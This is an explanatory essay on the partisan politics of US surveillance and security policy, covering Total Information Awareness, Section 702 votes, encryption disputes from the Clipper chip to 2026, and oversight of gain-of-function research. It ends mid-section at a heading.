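| Whole population, three independent tests | 300 million | 5,000 | 4,851 | 300 | 1.1 |

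The Congressional Research Service's terrorism example is weaker than it looks. It assumes that the software flags 30% of terrorists and 30% of innocent people, which is no better than choosing 300,000 names at random. If the false-alarm rate in the narrowed database were 1%, investigators would check only about eight people for each terrorist found. The objection is therefore strongest against searching the whole population and much weaker if analysts can narrow the search first.

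DARPA's answer depends on the tests being independent. If a farmer's fertiliser purchase triggers one alarm, a second program that reads the same purchase will probably repeat the mistake. Card companies can also correct their software by checking flagged transactions against billing records, but there have been too few terrorist attacks to provide much data for similar corrections. One of DARPA's own researchers, David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts, acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result", according to CBS News' *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*.

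### How the programme became notorious

The office's mission statement and seal made it easy to criticise. The statement promised "total information awareness", and the seal showed a pyramid topped by an all-seeing eye, with a Latin motto meaning "knowledge is power", as exl.pages.dev's *Information Awareness Office* describes. Technology journalists had already written about the programme without causing much alarm.

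That changed in November 2002, when William Safire, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, called it a "far-out Orwellian scenario". He called Poindexter a "ring-knocking master of deceit" and reminded readers of the Iran-Contra affair, in which Poindexter had overseen secret missile sales to Iran in exchange for American hostages and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Poindexter later told Harris that he had feared his past would damage the programme. After the column appeared, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, barred him from speaking publicly, so the programme lost its most knowledgeable defender.

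The opposition crossed party lines. Senator Russ Feingold, a Democrat, introduced a bill to restrict data mining by the Pentagon and other agencies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked the Pentagon's inspector general for an audit and asked the attorney general whether the FBI was involved. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center campaigned alongside them. Conservatives who distrusted government power had as much reason to object as liberals did, and they objected even though a Republican administration ran the programme.

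A similar project shows how TIA might have fared with less publicity. In September 2002 the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research unit at National Security Agency headquarters, awarded $64 million in contracts for Novel Intelligence from Massive Data (NIMD). At least six of TIA's contractors also worked on NIMD, but Congress left it alone. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) attributes its survival to a low profile and the lack of a polarising figure like Poindexter. The comparison supports the view that Poindexter tainted TIA, but it cannot isolate his effect because NIMD also had a duller name and no sinister seal.

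### The Wyden amendment and a new name

In February 2003 Congress added an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden to a general spending law. The amendment gave the defence secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence 90 days to report on the programme's spending, timetable, likely effectiveness and impact on privacy. Funding would stop if they failed to report, unless the president certified that a report was impracticable and that ending the research would endanger national security.

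The amendment also required Congress's specific approval before the Pentagon could deploy any part of TIA or transfer it to another agency. It exempted military operations overseas and foreign intelligence work against people who were not "US persons", a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents. Congress later used a similar exemption to let some of the work continue.

The Pentagon delivered its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) on the deadline, 20 May. DARPA had renamed the programme "Terrorism Information Awareness", keeping the same initials. The department said the old name had given some people the impression that the government would compile dossiers on US citizens. It said researchers were using only artificial data or intelligence the government had obtained legally. It also conceded that using the tools on Americans'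 records would raise "significant" privacy issues, and that existing law might rule out some uses.

Under the report's targets, the system would issue warnings within an hour of a triggering event, and its patterns would cover at least 90% of known past attacks by foreign terrorists. The 90% target did not limit false alarms, because a pattern loose enough to match almost everyone would meet it.

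The Senate had voted by late July to end the programme's funding, despite its new name and the report. The scandal over the Policy Analysis Market then gave Congress another reason to close the whole office.

### What Congress banned and what it allowed

Section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for 2004 broadly bans Total Information Awareness, with a large exception. The text appears in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Subsection (a) forbids spending on the programme under "this or any other Act". Subsection (c) defines the programme to include both of its names, any successor in any federal department, and the individual components that DARPA had developed. Without the exception, moving a component to another agency would have been illegal.

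The exception in subsection (a) made such a move possible. It authorises the "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" described in a classified annex and exempts them from the ban. The exception was public, but only people with access to the annex could see what the annex contained.

Subsection (b) limits the use of the exempted tools to lawful military operations abroad and lawful foreign intelligence activities that are "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". These limits are looser than they may appear:

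- They apply to "deployment or implementation", so research could continue without meeting them.
- They refer to citizens, so they give less protection to permanent residents than the term "US persons" would.
- The word "or" means that an operation conducted wholly overseas could involve American citizens there.

The legislators who negotiated the final text also listed the projects that could stay at DARPA: disease surveillance, two war-gaming projects and automated translation. They said that none of these belonged to TIA for the purposes of the ban, although DARPA's budget papers had named disease surveillance and one of the war-gaming projects among TIA's components.

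The privacy research was not on the list. It was part of Genisys, which DARPA had also named as a component of TIA, so it could continue only if the classified annex covered it. The provision that privacy campaigners celebrated therefore ended DARPA's public research on protecting privacy but allowed at least some of the search tools to continue in secret.

Some legislators defended the exception openly. On 25 September Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, said the surviving programmes had "all the safeguards" that protected citizens' civil liberties in foreign intelligence work. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who wrote Secrecy News, later said the whole congressional action "looks like a shell game".

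### What moved to the intelligence agencies

Congressional officials refused to say which projects had survived. People with direct knowledge of the contracts told the Associated Press that the surviving projects included some of the eighteen data-mining projects in Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, which looked for connections between people, places and events. Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006) gave more detail, based on documents and intelligence sources. The table combines that article with Harris's later one.

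| Part of TIA | Name after moving to ARDA | Last documented state |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype joining the tools into one system | Basketball | Funded until at least September 2004 |
| Genoa II, software to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks | Topsail | $3.7 million contract in October 2005; facing cancellation for lack of funds by February 2006 |
| Network on which agencies tested tools and shared intelligence | Research Development and Experimental Collaboration | Still in use in 2006, with the NSA as its biggest user |

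The evidence that these were the same projects is strong. An executive at the prototype's main contractor emailed subcontractors that "a new sponsor" would let them continue much of their previous work under the name Basketball. A colleague reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. Government documents described Basketball and the earlier prototype in exactly the same words.

The evidence that agencies used these tools to spy on Americans is much weaker. President George W. Bush authorised the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme in October 2001, before Poindexter's office existed, so TIA cannot have been its origin. Two former officials told Harris that the NSA tried some of TIA's tools on its own data, but that the software crashed under the volume. Poindexter's former deputy, Robert Popp, thought the NSA could plausibly have used similar tools in its eavesdropping programme but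 did not know whether it had.

At a Senate hearing in February 2006, Wyden asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had led the NSA when the projects moved, replied, "I'd like to answer in closed session."

The claim that the agencies abandoned the privacy research comes mainly from Harris's reporting. In January 2006, Harris and Naftali cited former officials associated with TIA, who said the work moved to the classified budget did not include the privacy research. In February, Harris wrote more cautiously that the NSA's research unit might have stopped or reduced it. By June, he reported without qualification that the unit had dropped both the privacy research and the audit trails meant to record abuse.

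These accounts are consistent but not independent, and people who had worked on TIA had an interest in portraying it as more careful than its successors. Poindexter regretted the loss, according to a passage from Harris's *The Watchers* quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Twice Chose to Forgo Privacy Protections in Domestic Data Mining Programs* (2011).

Nobody knows whether the privacy technology would have worked. A technical panel advising DARPA had warned of significant difficulties and called for much more research. DARPA had scheduled the first privacy algorithms for July to September 2003, the quarter in which Congress ended the programme.

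### Party votes on surveillance from Snowden to 2026

Later surveillance votes can help show whether legislators follow a settled party position or react to who is president. Most concern Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008. Section 702 lets agencies compel American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target, to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to and from those targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant.

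In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about this collection and the bulk gathering of Americans' phone records. That July the House rejected a proposal to end the phone records programme, by 217 votes to 205. Ninety-four Republicans and 111 Democrats voted for the proposal, so the leaks did not produce a simple party split.

Votes on extending Section 702 have varied much more. The table shows the share of each party's voting House members who supported an extension. The 2026 figures are approximate because they treat every member as a Democrat or a Republican.

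| House vote | President | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Obama | 40% | 97% | 57 points |
| January 2018 | Trump | 35% | 81% | 46 points |
| April 2024 | Biden | 71% | 59% | 12 points |
| April 2026 | Trump | 20% | 90% | 70 points |
| June 2026 | Trump | 3% | 91% | 88 points |

Republicans were generally more willing to extend the power, but since 2018 control of the White House appears to have mattered a great deal. Fixed party positions don't explain every vote, because Democrats became the stronger supporters in 2024 and then reversed themselves two years later. Support for their own president doesn't explain every vote either, since Democrats were not the stronger supporters under Obama.

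Votes on warrants show a similar shift. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant before searching for Americans' messages failed on a 212–212 tie. According to Communications Daily's *House Approves FISA Extension as Warrant Provision Narrowly Fails* (2024), 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats supported it. The Record reported that Biden's national security adviser and attorney general had phoned members to argue against it, and that more Democrats voted against a warrant requirement than in 2018.

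Donald Trump's position changed as well. In April 2024, as a candidate, he urged Republicans to "kill" the surveillance law. In 2026, as president, he said the military "desperately needs" Section 702, as quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*.

The two votes in 2026 make an especially useful comparison because Trump was president for both. In April, 42 Democrats supported a three-year extension, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had been a mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence. In June, only seven Democrats supported a short extension that left the law unchanged, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House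 intelligence committee and a supporter of Section 702, compared giving Pulte access to Section 702 data to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old".

This looks more like taint by association than party coding. Pulte's appointment was brief, and by November Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, again wanted to renew the law (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Other Democrats had not necessarily changed their minds. Himes expected the incoming Democratic majority to demand "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

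FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI statistics cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), so Democrats were not responding to a surge in searches. But their concern about Pulte need not have been partisan. When officials can search private messages without a judge's approval, the safety of that power depends partly on who is in charge. A warrant requirement would reduce legislators' need to trust a particular director. Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, says the cause now has a "huge following on both sides of the aisle".

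Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law's transition rules keep existing court authorisations in effect until they expire. Sledge gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. Like the end of TIA, the lapse stopped less surveillance than it appeared to, though this time the rule that allowed collection to continue was public.

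The government has also returned to combining databases, this time in the open. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records with one another, citing waste and fraud rather than terrorism. Wyden and other Democrats objected to consolidating personal data, as did Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman from Ohio. Trump acted by executive order, without a prior vote in Congress, so there is no roll call to compare with those on Section 702. Section 8131 had banned a particular programme and its successors but set no general rule against combining the government's records on Americans.

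## Encryption, a thirty-year dispute that never settled along party lines

An encrypted message can be read only with the right key, a secret string of digits. Since 1993, American administrations of both parties have looked for ways to let police and intelligence agencies read encrypted messages, and alliances of Democrats and Republicans have resisted these efforts. Legislators' committee or office has often been a better guide to their position on encryption than their party, whereas their positions on Section 702 depended partly on who was president.

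### Keys and spare keys

Anyone with enough computing power can break a cipher by trying every key. An *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find, and no computer could search all the values of a 128-bit key.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them, even under a court order. One way around this is key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of each key and releases it to officials with legal authority. Critics call any deliberate means of access a "back door", because a foreign spy who steals the copy can use it as easily as the police can.

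### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that manufacturers build an escrowed encryption chip, called Clipper, into telephones. Work on it had started before Clinton took office. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, designed its secret cipher, Skipjack, with an 80-bit key. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a 2011 retrospective by the computer scientist Matt Blaze, describes the extra step that distinguished Clipper from ordinary encryption hardware. Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field, a 128-bit package that the sending chip produced as follows:

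1. It encrypted a copy of the call's session key with its own permanent unit key.
2. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated partly from the session key.
3. It encrypted the whole package with a "family key" common to all the chips.

Police with a wiretap order would use the family key to open the package and read the serial number, then request the matching unit key. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, held one component of the unit key, and a division of the Treasury held the other. Each component was a random 80-bit string, and producing the unit key required combining the two bit by bit, so a thief with only one would know nothing about the key.

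The arrangement protected users from a single dishonest official but not from a dishonest administration, because the president was in charge of both agencies. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* lists NIST as the programme's manager and an escrow agent, and the Justice Department as the programme's sponsor and the agent for the family key.

Blaze, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to keep the cipher and shut out the police. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, exploited the fact that the receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key. It could not tell whether the package contained the real session key, so it relied on the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A cheat could generate random packages and test them on a chip until one passed. The chance of success within *n* attempts is

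1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^*n*,

which reaches one half after about 45,400 attempts. The average is 65,536, or roughly 40 minutes on the prototype card that Blaze used. An honest chip would then accept the call, but police who opened the package would find gibberish.

The search had to start again for each new session key, so it suited e-mail better than a phone call. AT&T, which was selling Clipper telephones, added that users of those phones could not get at the package as Blaze had done on the card. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and that its use was voluntary. The reply was partly fair, because Blaze had not exposed anyone's messages. But a voluntary system also left criminals free to buy something else. If they did, the escrowed keys would mostly belong to people the police had no interest in.

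Schneier's book describes a simpler trick, in which a caller sends a valid package copied from someone else's Clipper chip and the police attribute the call to the wrong person. Any defendant could then claim to be a victim of it, which would weaken the evidence in court. Clipper was defunct by 1996.

### Export controls and the bills of the 1990s

The government had to persuade companies to adopt Clipper, but it could also use export law, which treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Many sold the weak version at home too, to avoid maintaining two products. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 networked computers.

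The Clinton administration gave way on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a successor to key escrow. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. In January 2000 the administration allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review.

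Congress had been pressing for this, though some members wanted tighter controls. Bills on both sides had sponsors from both parties, as they did again in 2016.

| Proposal | Republican sponsor | Democratic sponsor | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-CODE Act, 1996 | Conrad Burns | Patrick Leahy | Loosen export controls |
| SAFE Act, 1997 | Bob Goodlatte | Zoe Lofgren | Loosen export controls and forbid compulsory key escrow |
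| E-PRIVACY Act, 1998 | John Ashcroft | Patrick Leahy | Loosen export controls and limit government access to keys |
| Secure Public Networks Act, 1997 | John McCain | Bob Kerrey | Promote key recovery and keep limits on exports |
| Oxley–Manton amendment, 1997 | Michael Oxley | Thomas Manton | Require products sold in America to give police immediate access |
| ENCRYPT Act, 2016 | Blake Farenthold | Ted Lieu | Stop states from requiring back doors |
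| Compliance with Court Orders Act, 2016 draft | Richard Burr | Dianne Feinstein | Require companies to hand over readable data under court order |

More than half the members of the House sponsored some version of the SAFE Act. Two committees with Republican majorities treated the bill differently, which shows how much jurisdiction mattered. The National Security Committee, which oversaw the armed forces, voted 45–1 to replace the bill's export provisions with stricter ones. That amendment came from Curt Weldon, a Republican, and Ron Dellums, one of the most liberal Democrats in Congress. The Commerce Committee rejected the Oxley–Manton amendment 35–16.

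None of these proposals became law, and none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so there is no roll call to calculate a party gap from. Each side found sponsors in both parties, but two sponsors on a bill are little evidence of how other members would have voted.

### Apple and the FBI in 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used, but ten wrong guesses at the passcode could erase its data. In February 2016 the Obama administration's Justice Department obtained a court order under the All Writs Act of 1789 requiring Apple to write software that would disable this protection. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other phones. In March the government dropped the case because an outside party had opened the phone, so the courts never decided whether Apple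 had to comply.

The best-known poll, Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple*, found almost no difference between the parties. In it, 56% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats said Apple should unlock the phone. Independents who leaned towards a party differed sharply, with 58% of Republican leaners and 34% of Democratic leaners siding with the FBI. If leaners made up a third of each party's supporters, counting them as party members, as the Annenberg vaccine survey did, would raise the gap between the parties to about nine points, still well below the gap over the hepatitis B vaccine.

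Other polls suggest the parties were not quite so close. A Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by Fortune (2016) found that 46% sided with Apple and 35% were against it, with Democrats more favourable to Apple than Republicans. Two weeks later, a *Wall Street Journal*/NBC News poll covered by Fortune (2016) found that 42% wanted Apple to cooperate and 47% did not. Republicans in that poll worried more that the government was doing too little for national security, while half of Democrats feared it would go too far and invade people's privacy. Those attitudes could easily have grown into a party gap.

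Elite cues may explain why the partisan gap stayed small in Pew's poll. A Democratic administration had brought the case, and Donald Trump, then the leading Republican candidate for president, called for a boycott of Apple while Pew was conducting its interviews. Loyal followers of either would have sided with the FBI. Pew's wording may also have raised support for the FBI in both parties without changing the gap. As WGBH (2016) notes, Pew asked whether Apple should unlock the phone, but the court had ordered Apple only to help the FBI bypass the auto-erase function.

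In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, published a draft bill. It would have required technology companies to give courts data in an "intelligible" form, or help the government obtain it. A company could not have complied while selling end-to-end encryption to which it held no key. Senator Ron Wyden promised to filibuster the bill. The Obama White House did not endorse it, and the sponsors never formally introduced it.

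### When people change jobs

John Ashcroft is the usual example of a politician whose view changed with his job. In 1997, as a Republican senator, he attacked the Clinton administration's plans for access to private keys in an article titled "Keep Big Brother's Hands off the Internet". As George W. Bush's attorney general, he championed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers. In 2003 his Justice Department drafted a bill that would have added prison time for using encryption to conceal a felony.

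The reversal on encryption itself was smaller than this suggests. Ashcroft did not revive key escrow, and even the SAFE Act would have punished people for using encryption to further a crime. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also changed the views of many legislators on surveillance, including some who stayed in the same job.

Mike McConnell, who ran the NSA when the government launched Clipper, came to support strong encryption. In 2015, long after leaving the agency, he co-wrote a *Washington Post* article arguing that its widespread use was worth the loss of government access. The FBI's position hardly changed. Louis Freeh, James Comey and Christopher Wray, directors appointed by Clinton, Obama and Trump, all complained that encryption was putting evidence out of reach.

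The office a politician holds does not always explain their position on encryption. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, first sided with the FBI against Apple, then changed position in March 2016 after briefings on the technical risks. In 2019, as chairman of the judiciary committee, he threatened technology companies with legislation if they did not provide access.

### Salt Typhoon and the official advice to encrypt

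In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US telephone companies. A 1994 law requires carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, and the hackers reached some of the systems used for this. That December the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

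The intrusion gave critics of back doors a real case in which foreign spies had reached a system built for the police. It does not prove that the wiretap law caused the breach, because the hackers also collected call records and exploited ordinary weaknesses in the carriers' networks. The FBI kept its position and recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, which would still let companies answer a warrant. Two parts of the same administration therefore gave different advice on the central question.

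### Britain's orders to Apple

In January 2025 Britain's Labour government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted data on iCloud, its online storage service. It used a power that Parliament created under a Conservative government in 2016. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order covered users worldwide, including those who had turned on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain in February and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance.

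The strongest political opposition came from the Trump administration. Trump compared the order to something you hear about with China. Nine years earlier, he had called for a boycott of Apple for resisting a similar FBI demand. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the requirement because it affected Americans. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the tribunal's judges, recount that newspapers then reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, and that British officials said Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. Computer Weekly reported that the new order covered only British users. American pressure seems to have depended more on whose data was at risk than on any party's view of encryption.

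The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October 2025 because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. On 19 November the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, after officials had refused to say so for almost two years. The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful. A hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). A government spokesperson said that the notice only required Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police, and that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety.

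Wyden and the Republican congressman Warren Davidson had jointly written to the tribunal asking for more openness. They said Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American attorney general and vice president on the matter but forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

### Europe's proposal to scan private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted chats. A service can do this without breaking the encryption by scanning messages on the phone before encrypting them. Software compares each image with a database of known illegal images, or uses AI to judge new ones. Supporters say this leaves encryption intact. Critics reply that the message is no longer private, and that a government could add other material to the database.

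Both support for compulsory scanning and opposition to it crossed party lines. Spain's Socialist-led government and Viktor Orbán's right-wing government in Hungary both supported it. In 2023 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee voted 51–2 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from scanning. In October 2025 politicians from both the conservative and social democratic parties in Germany's governing coalition rejected compulsory scanning. The next month, the member states' governments agreed on a text without it, which they then had to negotiate with the Parliament.

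### The NSA and the AI companies in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

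Months earlier, the Trump administration had privately asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. Reuters' sources, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The joint statement mentions restricted access to the findings but no pause, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

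The NSA is now considering stricter limits, according to the Reuters report. It might require security clearances for sensitive work, restrict what customers can do with commercial models, and ask to see significant findings first. The first two would make attacks harder to develop. The third would also help the NSA break other countries' codes, which is part of its job, because it could learn of weaknesses before anyone fixed them. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

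In this dispute, unlike the one over Clipper, the NSA wants the public to adopt stronger encryption, and the companies largely agree. The White House promoted their joint statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees what. No party division has appeared, but the public has known about the matter for only a few days, too short a time for the parties to settle on positions.

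### Why neither party adopted the cause

Each party includes people who want stronger policing and people who distrust government power, which may explain why the encryption dispute never settled along party lines. The mixed sponsorship of the bills fits this explanation, but an internal split cannot be enough to prevent a party gap, because both parties are also split over Section 702 and a wide gap has opened there.

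Politicians of both parties had a reason to resist encryption controls, because software companies were losing foreign sales in the 1990s and their products had users in every congressional district. This explains the campaign against export controls better than it explains the bipartisan support for keeping them. A company can also have customers in both parties and still see its product become the subject of a political fight, as Merck did with its HPV vaccine.

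The main technical objection to back doors suits both parties because it is about security. It lets a Republican oppose key escrow without seeming indifferent to crime, and a Democrat do so without attacking the police. Neither has to deny that criminals use encryption. Campbell and Kay found that people play down a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy. Here, though, opponents can offer their own remedy, stronger protection against thieves and spies. Both sides could likewise use the false-alarm objection to Total Information Awareness.

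A conflict between agencies and companies best fits the American record. The FBI wants evidence whichever party holds the White House, so each administration inherits its demands. An opposition party that tried to make encryption its own cause would soon have to explain what its officials had said while in government. This reasoning should also apply to Section 702, however, since the agencies want that power under every president.

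Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, so legislators must vote, party leaders must take a position, and members can use the vote to show distrust of a president. Encryption policy has no such deadline. The nearest equivalent is a House vote in June 2014 on an amendment that barred funding for compulsory back doors and for warrantless searches of Americans' messages. It passed with the support of about 84% of voting Democrats and 59% of voting Republicans. The ban on funding searches may account for most of that gap, but the vote suggests that regular votes on encryption could have divided the parties more than the record of bills implies.

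### Whether the subject is just too obscure

Voters probably had no party position on Clipper because they had never thought about it, but that explanation fits the Apple dispute less well. In Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), 39% of adults had heard a lot about the court order, 36% a little and 24% nothing. People who had heard a lot held much the same views as people who had heard less, though Pew did not report whether the well-informed divided by party. Legislators knew the subject and still formed alliances across party lines, so obscurity cannot explain their positions. Research on opinion during the pandemic suggests that new and obscure subjects may even be the easiest to politicise.

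A narrower, stronger version of the objection is that people could know about a killer's locked phone without having a settled view on who should hold encryption keys. Within about a week, Pew found a majority for the FBI and Reuters/Ipsos found more people on Apple's side. Opinions that unsettled could still follow party leaders if the leaders took opposite sides, which the most prominent ones did not do in 2016.

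## Oversight of gain-of-function research before and after the pandemic

Gain-of-function research alters a virus, bacterium or toxin so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures. But an altered pathogen could escape from the laboratory. From 2011 to 2019, American scientists debated how tightly the government should control such work, and neither political party adopted the issue as its own. After 2020, the debate merged with the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, and restricting the research became a Republican cause.

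### Where the boundary lies

The term "gain-of-function" literally covers much harmless biology, because researchers routinely give microbes new abilities. Regulators want to catch only the small part that could cause a disaster. One approach is to list dangerous pathogens and review risky work on them. A list is easy to apply, but it misses unlisted microbes that an experiment makes dangerous.

The alternative is to review any experiment that experts reasonably expect to produce a dangerous pathogen. When the government's biosecurity advisers proposed such a rule, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, applauded it, telling the *New York Times* that "the outcome is what matters" (Zimmer and Mueller 2023).

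But a rule based on an experiment's expected outcome depends on a forecast, and scientists often run experiments because they cannot predict the result. The researcher applying for funding is usually best placed to make the forecast, but also has a financial interest in it.

### Bird flu, a pause and a review panel

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work until January 2013, and the government issued new rules the following month, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

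The argument resumed in 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. A group of scientists that included Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, called for limits on creating new pathogens that could start a pandemic. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that the public needed the results.

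Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that a year of such flu research in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier put the risk at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on accident records from other high-security laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied together the protection from each safeguard in Rotterdam. His method has the same weakness as Total Information Awareness's successive tests, because it is valid only if safeguards fail independently, and they can fail together.

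In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause stopped about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, later exempted about half of them.

Administrations of both parties developed the framework that replaced the pause. Obama's science office issued guidance in January 2017, and Trump's health department adopted a review process based on it that December. If an experiment might create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen, the funding agency was to refer it to a panel in the health department, which would weigh the risks against the benefits. By 2021 the panel had reviewed three projects. Critics complained that it worked largely in secret and ignored privately funded research (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

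The low count may mean that very few experiments were that dangerous, or that NIH referred too few. The government's advisers met in January 2020 to discuss reforms, as a new coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan.

### Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci

NIH had funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. At a Senate hearing in May 2021, Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, accused Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, of funding gain-of-function research there. Fauci replied that NIH had never done so. In July, Paul reminded Fauci that lying to Congress is a crime, and Fauci answered that if anyone was lying, it was Paul.

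Much of this quarrel was about definitions. Paul used "gain-of-function" to mean experiments that give a virus new abilities, while Fauci relied on NIH staff's judgement that the Wuhan work fell outside the government's rules. In May 2024 NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told a House subcommittee that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the "generic" sense of the term, but that the government did not regulate research in that sense.

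By 2021 Fauci was a hero to many Democrats and a villain to many Republicans, so a technical question about the scope of a rule became a test of which side people were on. The issue's association with party has lasted. On 28 July 2026 NIH announced new restrictions on gain-of-function research. The next day, Fauci invoked his right against self-incrimination and declined to answer dozens of questions at a Republican-led hearing (AP, *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing*, 2026).

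### Where the virus came from, and whether research needs review

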